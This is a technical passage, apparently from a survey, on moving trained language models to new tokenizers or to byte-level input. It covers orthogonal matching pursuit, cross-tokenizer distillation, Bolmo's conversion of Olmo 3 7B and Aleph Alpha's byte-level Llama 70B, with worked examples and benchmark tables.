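In the experiment described earlier, Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave Mistral NeMo the tokenizer of Llama 3. Llama 3 is the donor here and Mistral NeMo the base model. Tokens in both vocabularies keep their old embeddings. Each of the other tokens has an embedding in the donor but none in the base model, and a method from signal processing, orthogonal matching pursuit, fills the gap:

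1. Take the new token's donor embedding as the remainder.
2. Find the shared token whose donor embedding has the largest dot product with the remainder, ignoring the sign, and put it on a list.
3. Calculate the weights with which the listed tokens best reproduce the new token's donor embedding.
4. Subtract this approximation from the donor embedding to get a new remainder, and go back to step 2 until the list has k tokens.
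5. Add up the base model's embeddings of the listed tokens, using the same weights.

Suppose the new token is *boathouse*, with the donor embedding (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), and k is 2. Three shared tokens have the donor embeddings *boat* = (1, 0, 0), *house* = (0, 1, 0) and *tree* = (0, 0, 1). The dot products are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, so the method picks *house* with a weight of 0.8. The remainder is (0.5, 0, 0.1), so it picks *boat* next, with a weight of 0.5. If the base model has *boat* = (2, 0) and *house* = (1, 3), the new embedding is

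0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 3) = (1.8, 2.4)

The two models can use vectors of different lengths because only the weights in the sum carry over. The method assumes that separately trained models arrange their embeddings in roughly the same shape, but rotated. Rotating a weighted sum gives the same result as rotating each vector and then adding them with the same weights, so weights that work in one model should also work in the other. Goddard and Fernandes Neto don't try to prove that this always holds.

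Real lists are messier than the example. With k = 8, the mixture for the Chinese token for fluorine includes *fluoride*, *lithium* and the Chinese word for oxygen, but it also includes the fragment *aa*, which gets a larger weight than *fluoride*. The paper recommends k = 64.

| | Mistral NeMo with Llama 3's tokenizer: MMLU | GSM8K | Bits per byte | Qwen2.5 7B with Mistral NeMo's tokenizer: MMLU | GSM8K | Bits per byte |
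|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 64.5% | 55.9% | 0.530 | 72.0% | 82.6% | 0.585 |
| Matching pursuit | 62.2% | 14.6% | 0.742 | 70.6% | 78.0% | 0.678 |
| Same average vector for every new token | 59.4% | 5.2% | 0.899 | 68.4% | 79.0% | 0.752 |
| Zeros for every new token | 58.5% | 3.3% | 0.988 | 68.7% | 77.8% | 0.772 |

(MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K school arithmetic. Bits per byte is for Wikipedia text.)

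Arithmetic scores collapsed only when the two tokenizers grouped digits differently. Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo both use single digits, and arithmetic scores fell by less than five points between them. Using zeros instead of matching pursuit worked about as well in that case, so the small loss was due to the shared digit tokens rather than the method. Qwen2.5's score on a collection of exam questions still fell from 56.4% to 44.2% despite the matching digits.

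A test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model provides less evidence about the method. The new vocabulary still contained 86% of the old tokens, including almost all the English ones that the tests use, so filling the new rows with zeros gave nearly the same scores. The original model also solved only 6.75% of the arithmetic problems, so its score could not fall much. With k = 32, one H100 processor handled about 41,000 new tokens in 74 seconds.

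Good starting values also matter less once training begins. Goddard and Fernandes Neto trained the small Llama model on 2 billion more tokens, once with starting values from matching pursuit and once with values from FOCUS, an older method. The FOCUS version started at 0.887 bits per byte and the matching pursuit version at 0.716, but both ended at 0.673. The matching pursuit version still scored about three points higher on MMLU.

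### Networks that predict embeddings

In 2024, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić proposed training a separate network to produce embeddings for any tokenizer. Each training step samples a new tokenizer at random. The network predicts embeddings for its tokens, the language model tries to predict text with them, and the errors are used to update the network. Afterwards, a developer can get embeddings for a tokenizer not used in training, without training the network further.

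This moves the computation to the start. Goddard and Fernandes Neto spent 39 hours on eight H100s training such a network for the small Llama model, then two minutes applying it. The resulting model did poorly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 36.7% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) improved the training by having the network reproduce the original model's predictions instead of just predicting text. With Llama 3's tokenizer, Gemma 2 2B then averaged 51.9 on eight tests, up from 49.7 with the older training but still below the original model's 61.8. Such a network is most useful for trying many tokenizers on one model, while training the model itself is better for a single switch.

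### Training a model to imitate itself

The same 2025 work treats a change of tokenizer as distillation, with the original model as the teacher and a copy with the new tokenizer as the student. Both process the same text. Like the CSD method described earlier, this method compares chunks of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both models.

Suppose the teacher has *lowest* as one token and gives it a probability of 0.20. The student splits it into *low* and *est*, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, so its probability for the chunk is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Comparing every possible chunk would be impossible because there are infinitely many. The method therefore compares only two outcomes, this chunk and anything else:

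loss = 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.15) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.009

The loss falls to zero when the student also reaches 0.20.

Token borders can distort this comparison. If a text contains the token *Worl*, the next letter can't be *d*, because the tokenizer would have used *World*. The teacher's probability for *Worl* therefore excludes cases where *d* comes next, but the probability from a student with other tokens may not. The researchers correct for this by multiplying the chunk's probability by the probability that the next token starts with a space or line break, so that both models estimate the chance that a word ends there.

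They trained two instruction-tuned models on about 0.6 billion tokens, updating only a small set of added weights. The table gives average scores on seven tests.

| Model and new tokenizer | Original | Ordinary training | Imitation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, single bytes | 58.0 | 46.5 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
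| Llama 3.2 3B, single bytes | 59.3 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.5 |

Llama lost less than a point on average with Qwen2's tokenizer, although its score on Chinese exam questions fell from 40.2 to 33.3. Moving to bytes lowered scores much more. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 76.6 to 49.2 with imitation alone. Even with the best method, the converted models lost about six points on average. The researchers suggest that a model has to adapt so much to single bytes that copying its old behaviour matters less.

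Models with the same tokenizer can also be combined by averaging their predicted probabilities. Doing this with the converted Gemma and Llama models and Qwen2.5 1.5B gave a score of 60.8, higher than any of the three original models. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large as the three together, scored 66.5 on its own.

The method also works for ordinary distillation from a large model to a small one, though the gain is modest. Gemma 2 2B averaged 53.3% on two mathematics tests with an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model as the teacher, compared with 51.7% after training on the same problems without a teacher.

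Earlier ways of distilling across tokenizers could make a student worse. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to improve Gemma 2 2B's arithmetic with a Qwen mathematics model as the teacher. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 52.3% to 47.1% with a method that matches probabilities by rank, regardless of which tokens they belong to. It scored 51.5% with another method, which learns a conversion between the two models' internal vectors.

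Comparing whole chunks has a weakness too, because a single number per chunk can't indicate which of the student's tokens should have received more probability, as *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out. Bytes could solve this by serving as a common unit. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) adds simple output layers that predict bytes. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B, the model learned to predict bytes, and its token predictions also improved.

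### How byte-level models group bytes

For English text, a model that reads single bytes has to run all its layers on a sequence about four times as long as the tokenized version. Most recent designs reduce this work by grouping bytes into patches. A small encoder reads the bytes and produces one vector per patch, a large transformer processes the patches, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes. The large transformer does most of the computation, so the total depends mainly on the number of patches.

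The designs differ in how they place the borders. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a separate small model to estimate how predictable the next byte is. *KazByte* (2026), on adapting Qwen models to Kazakh, gives the rule. A new patch starts wherever the entropy H exceeds a threshold:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over all 256 byte values v

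If four bytes are equally likely to come next, the entropy H is 2 bits. If one byte has a probability of 99% and another 1%, H is 0.08 bits. The start of a word is hard to predict, so it usually begins a new patch, while a predictable ending stays in the current one.

H-Net, a 2025 design by Hwang, Wang and Gu, learns its borders along with the rest of the model. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and places a border where they point in sufficiently different directions. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, instead uses a fixed rule in its HAT models that follows the Unicode standard's guidelines for splitting text into words.

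Long patches make the decoder's task harder because the large transformer provides information only once per patch, and that information becomes increasingly out of date towards the patch's end. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) calls this patch lag.

*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) recounts that BLT's developers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes and found that they could match token-based models for the same computation. Patches may not be essential, since Wang and colleagues found that models reading single bytes increasingly outperformed token-based ones as they grew, though the byte models needed more computation. These models had developed something like a tokenizer, collecting information about the nearby text at certain positions. Up to a quarter of the middle layers could work with only this local information without lowering the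 scores.

Even so, the leading models all still use tokens. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that byte models trained from scratch can't keep up with the constant improvements in data and training methods for token-based models, and proposes converting a good existing model to bytes instead.

### Bolmo: converting a trained model to bytes

Bolmo 7B comes from Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Minixhofer and colleagues kept its transformer layers and replaced the parts before and after them with a one-layer encoder and a four-layer decoder. The new layers have more parameters than the output matrix they replace, so Bolmo is about 330 million parameters larger than Olmo 3. Bolmo also keeps the old input embeddings, and at every byte it adds the embedding of the longest old token that ends there.

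The main difficulty was reproducing the old token borders, because a tokenizer looks ahead. It may place a border after *flower* in *flowerbed* but not in *flowers*, so the border can't be determined from *flower* alone. Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt, which is enough to match more than 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. It can't look ahead when it generates text, so it predicts with each byte whether the patch ends there, using an output vocabulary of 512 entries, two for each byte value.

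Training had two stages. In the first, on 9.8 billion tokens of text, the old layers stayed frozen while the new parts learned to imitate the tokenizer and the embedding matrices. For example, the decoder had to give the bytes of *cat* the same combined probability as Olmo 3 gave the token:

p(c) × p(a after c) × p(t and end of patch after ca) = p(*cat*)

In the second stage, the whole model trained on another 39.3 billion tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues say the training took less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget, but that figure covers only the second stage. Including the first stage raises the total by a quarter, to 49.1 billion tokens.

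| Average score | Olmo 3 7B (tokens) | Bolmo 7B (converted) | BLT 7B (from scratch) | HAT 7B (from scratch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 | 49.3 | 47.9 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 | 35.8 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 65.5 | 49.0 | 62.1 |
| Other multiple-choice questions | 77.7 | 75.8 | 56.6 | 66.5 |
| Answering in free text | 72.4 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 71.3 |

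Bolmo scored within two points of Olmo 3 except in mathematics, where it lost more than six points, and in spelling, where it gained 19. Its training text included 75 million tokens of spelling exercises, but Olmo 3 still spelled worse than Bolmo after training on the same text. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of Bolmo's losses to the further training, because that training also lowered Olmo 3's scores.

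The programming average can mislead, because Bolmo solved more problems than Olmo 3 with 16 attempts at each, but usually fewer with only one. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, Bolmo solved 40.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 49.0% for Olmo 3.

BLT and HAT learned from different and probably less text, so their low scores don't show that training on bytes from scratch fails. A smaller comparison had similar results. On a broad set of tests, Bolmo 1B scored 58.2, and OLMo 2 1B, the model it came from, scored 58.3. The better of two H-Net models scored 53.2. BLT 1B scored 58.5, but it has 4.5 billion parameters counting its large lookup tables.

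Bolmo generates about 125 bytes a second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, its source model. It would overtake Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch. When Minixhofer and colleagues trained the 1B model to use longer patches by skipping some of the old boundaries, its scores declined gradually. A token-based model can also use longer tokens, but it needs a larger vocabulary for them. Somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries, the 1B model's output matrix required so much computation that bytes were the better choice.

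These speeds are for one request at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which is harder with patches because texts reach patch boundaries at different times.

A converted model can also inherit instruction tuning from its source model. Minixhofer and colleagues subtracted the base Olmo 3's layer weights from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to Bolmo's layers. Without further training, Bolmo's IFEval score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-tuned Olmo 3. This is much better than the byte models described above, which lost instruction-following ability. The result makes it plausible that safety training could carry over in the same way, although IFEval doesn't test refusals. The method doesn't work for every model, because the tuned layers have to remain compatible with the base model's embeddings.

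### Cheaper conversions

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted two other small models on a single machine with eight H100s. They compare their results with published figures for earlier conversions:

| Design and source model | Training text | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| BLT, from Llama 3.1 8B | 220 billion bytes | 7.3 points |
| H-Net, from Llama 3.2 3B | 189 billion bytes | 3.0 points |
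| Bao and colleagues, from Llama 3.2 3B | 125 billion bytes | 2.9 points |
| Bao and colleagues, from Qwen3 4B | 125 billion bytes | 2.2 points |

(Bolmo used about 216 billion bytes. The BLT average covers fewer tests than the others.)

Bao and colleagues list a loss of 4.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B when the method that compares chunks is used to move it to bytes. That figure covers only three of the seven tests in the original work and omits instruction-following, which was affected most. The loss over all seven tests was 7.3 points.

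Bao and colleagues taught the new parts one skill at a time. The encoder first learned to produce a vector for each old token that resembled the token's embedding. The layers then learned to imitate the original model's predictions, and the model learned to place the borders last. When they skipped the first step and used the same amount of text for imitation, Llama's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 31.2% instead of 70.7%.

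Writing bytes seems to be harder to learn than reading them. After training on 30 billion bytes, the converted models read bytes but still wrote tokens, and had lost only 1.3 and 1.7 points. Training them to write bytes as well took another 95 billion bytes and increased the losses to those in the table.

### Are patches just another tokenizer?

The same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others, as the byte premium of about 3.5 for Burmese shows. Patches can reduce this disadvantage, since the large transformer runs once per patch, and a patch can contain a whole Burmese word. But the encoder and decoder still process every byte.

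Patches can also reproduce the old tokenizer's unequal treatment of languages. Bolmo learns its patch borders from Olmo's tokenizer, so a language that the tokenizer splits into many small tokens will normally get many small patches too. The models of Bao and colleagues learn their borders the same way. Minixhofer and colleagues leave open how far patches can make up for UTF-8's bias, and suggest trying encodings that treat scripts more evenly. They also consider the common label "tokenizer-free" inaccurate, because UTF-8 acts as a tokenizer with 256 entries.

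Alqahtani and colleagues object more broadly that byte-level methods only move the design problem elsewhere, because the model then has to learn the structure of words by itself. Reviewers of the original HAT design similarly called it a rule-based tokenizer.

Replying to the reviewers in *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), Aleph Alpha concedes that its splitting rule is technically a tokenizer, but one whose vocabulary would include every possible sequence of bytes. Three bytes alone allow almost 17 million combinations, far too many for an embedding matrix. HAT instead computes each word's vector from its bytes, so *car* and *cars* start out related, which they wouldn't if each were an arbitrary token number.

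The reply is convincing about the vocabulary. A model without a fixed list of tokens can't have an entry like *safeguar* that it never learned, and doesn't need new rows for a new language. But someone still has to decide where to split the text. Aleph Alpha's rule separates *FooBar* into *Foo* and *Bar*, much as o200k's splitting rules do. A hand-written rule can also contain mistakes, like the one that breaks Nepali words at every vowel sign. Patch borders are easier to correct later, at least in Bolmo, where further training moved them without changing the vocabulary.

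### Conversion at 70 billion parameters

The largest published conversion appears to be Aleph Alpha's version of Llama 3.1 70B. The company kept Meta's transformer layers, added a new encoder and decoder, and trained the result on about 118 billion words, mostly English with some German. Meta pretrained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, so the conversion used roughly 1% as much text. Converting the 8-billion-parameter version used 1.3%.

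Even one percent of a large training run takes a lot of computation. The main layers of the 70B model needed about 5 × 10²² operations, assuming six operations per parameter for each word. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 34,000 hours to do this. That is less than 2% of the processor time OpenAI used for the larger gpt-oss model, but too much for most university groups.

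| | Llama 3.1 8B | Converted 8B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Converted 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0% | 65.7% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 69.5% | 62.3% | 75.7% | 58.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.1% | 30.8% | 54.5% | 36.0% |
| ARC-Challenge in German | 47.4% | 53.7% | 65.3% | 66.9% |

The 8B model lost some factual knowledge but improved in German, probably because the further training included German text. It also needs fewer steps for the same text, since each position in its main layers covers more bytes than a Llama token does. On the MMLU questions, a position covers 5.2 bytes of English, compared with 4.3 for Llama, and 6.0 bytes of German, compared with 3.3. With many requests at once, however, Aleph Alpha's software is still slower than a token-based model that does the same amount of computation.

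The 70B results are harder to interpret because Aleph Alpha compared the model only with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later release with Meta's own instruction tuning. The converted model scored 18 points lower on GPQA, which could come from the conversion or from weaker tuning. In direct comparisons of chat answers, it won 63% of the time in English and 64% in German. Aleph Alpha lists only one safety test, which measures gender bias in interpreting pronouns. The converted model scored 67.9% on it, and Llama scored 84.3%.

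No developer has published a conversion of a larger model, though Anthropic may have moved one to a new tokenizer for Opus 4.7.
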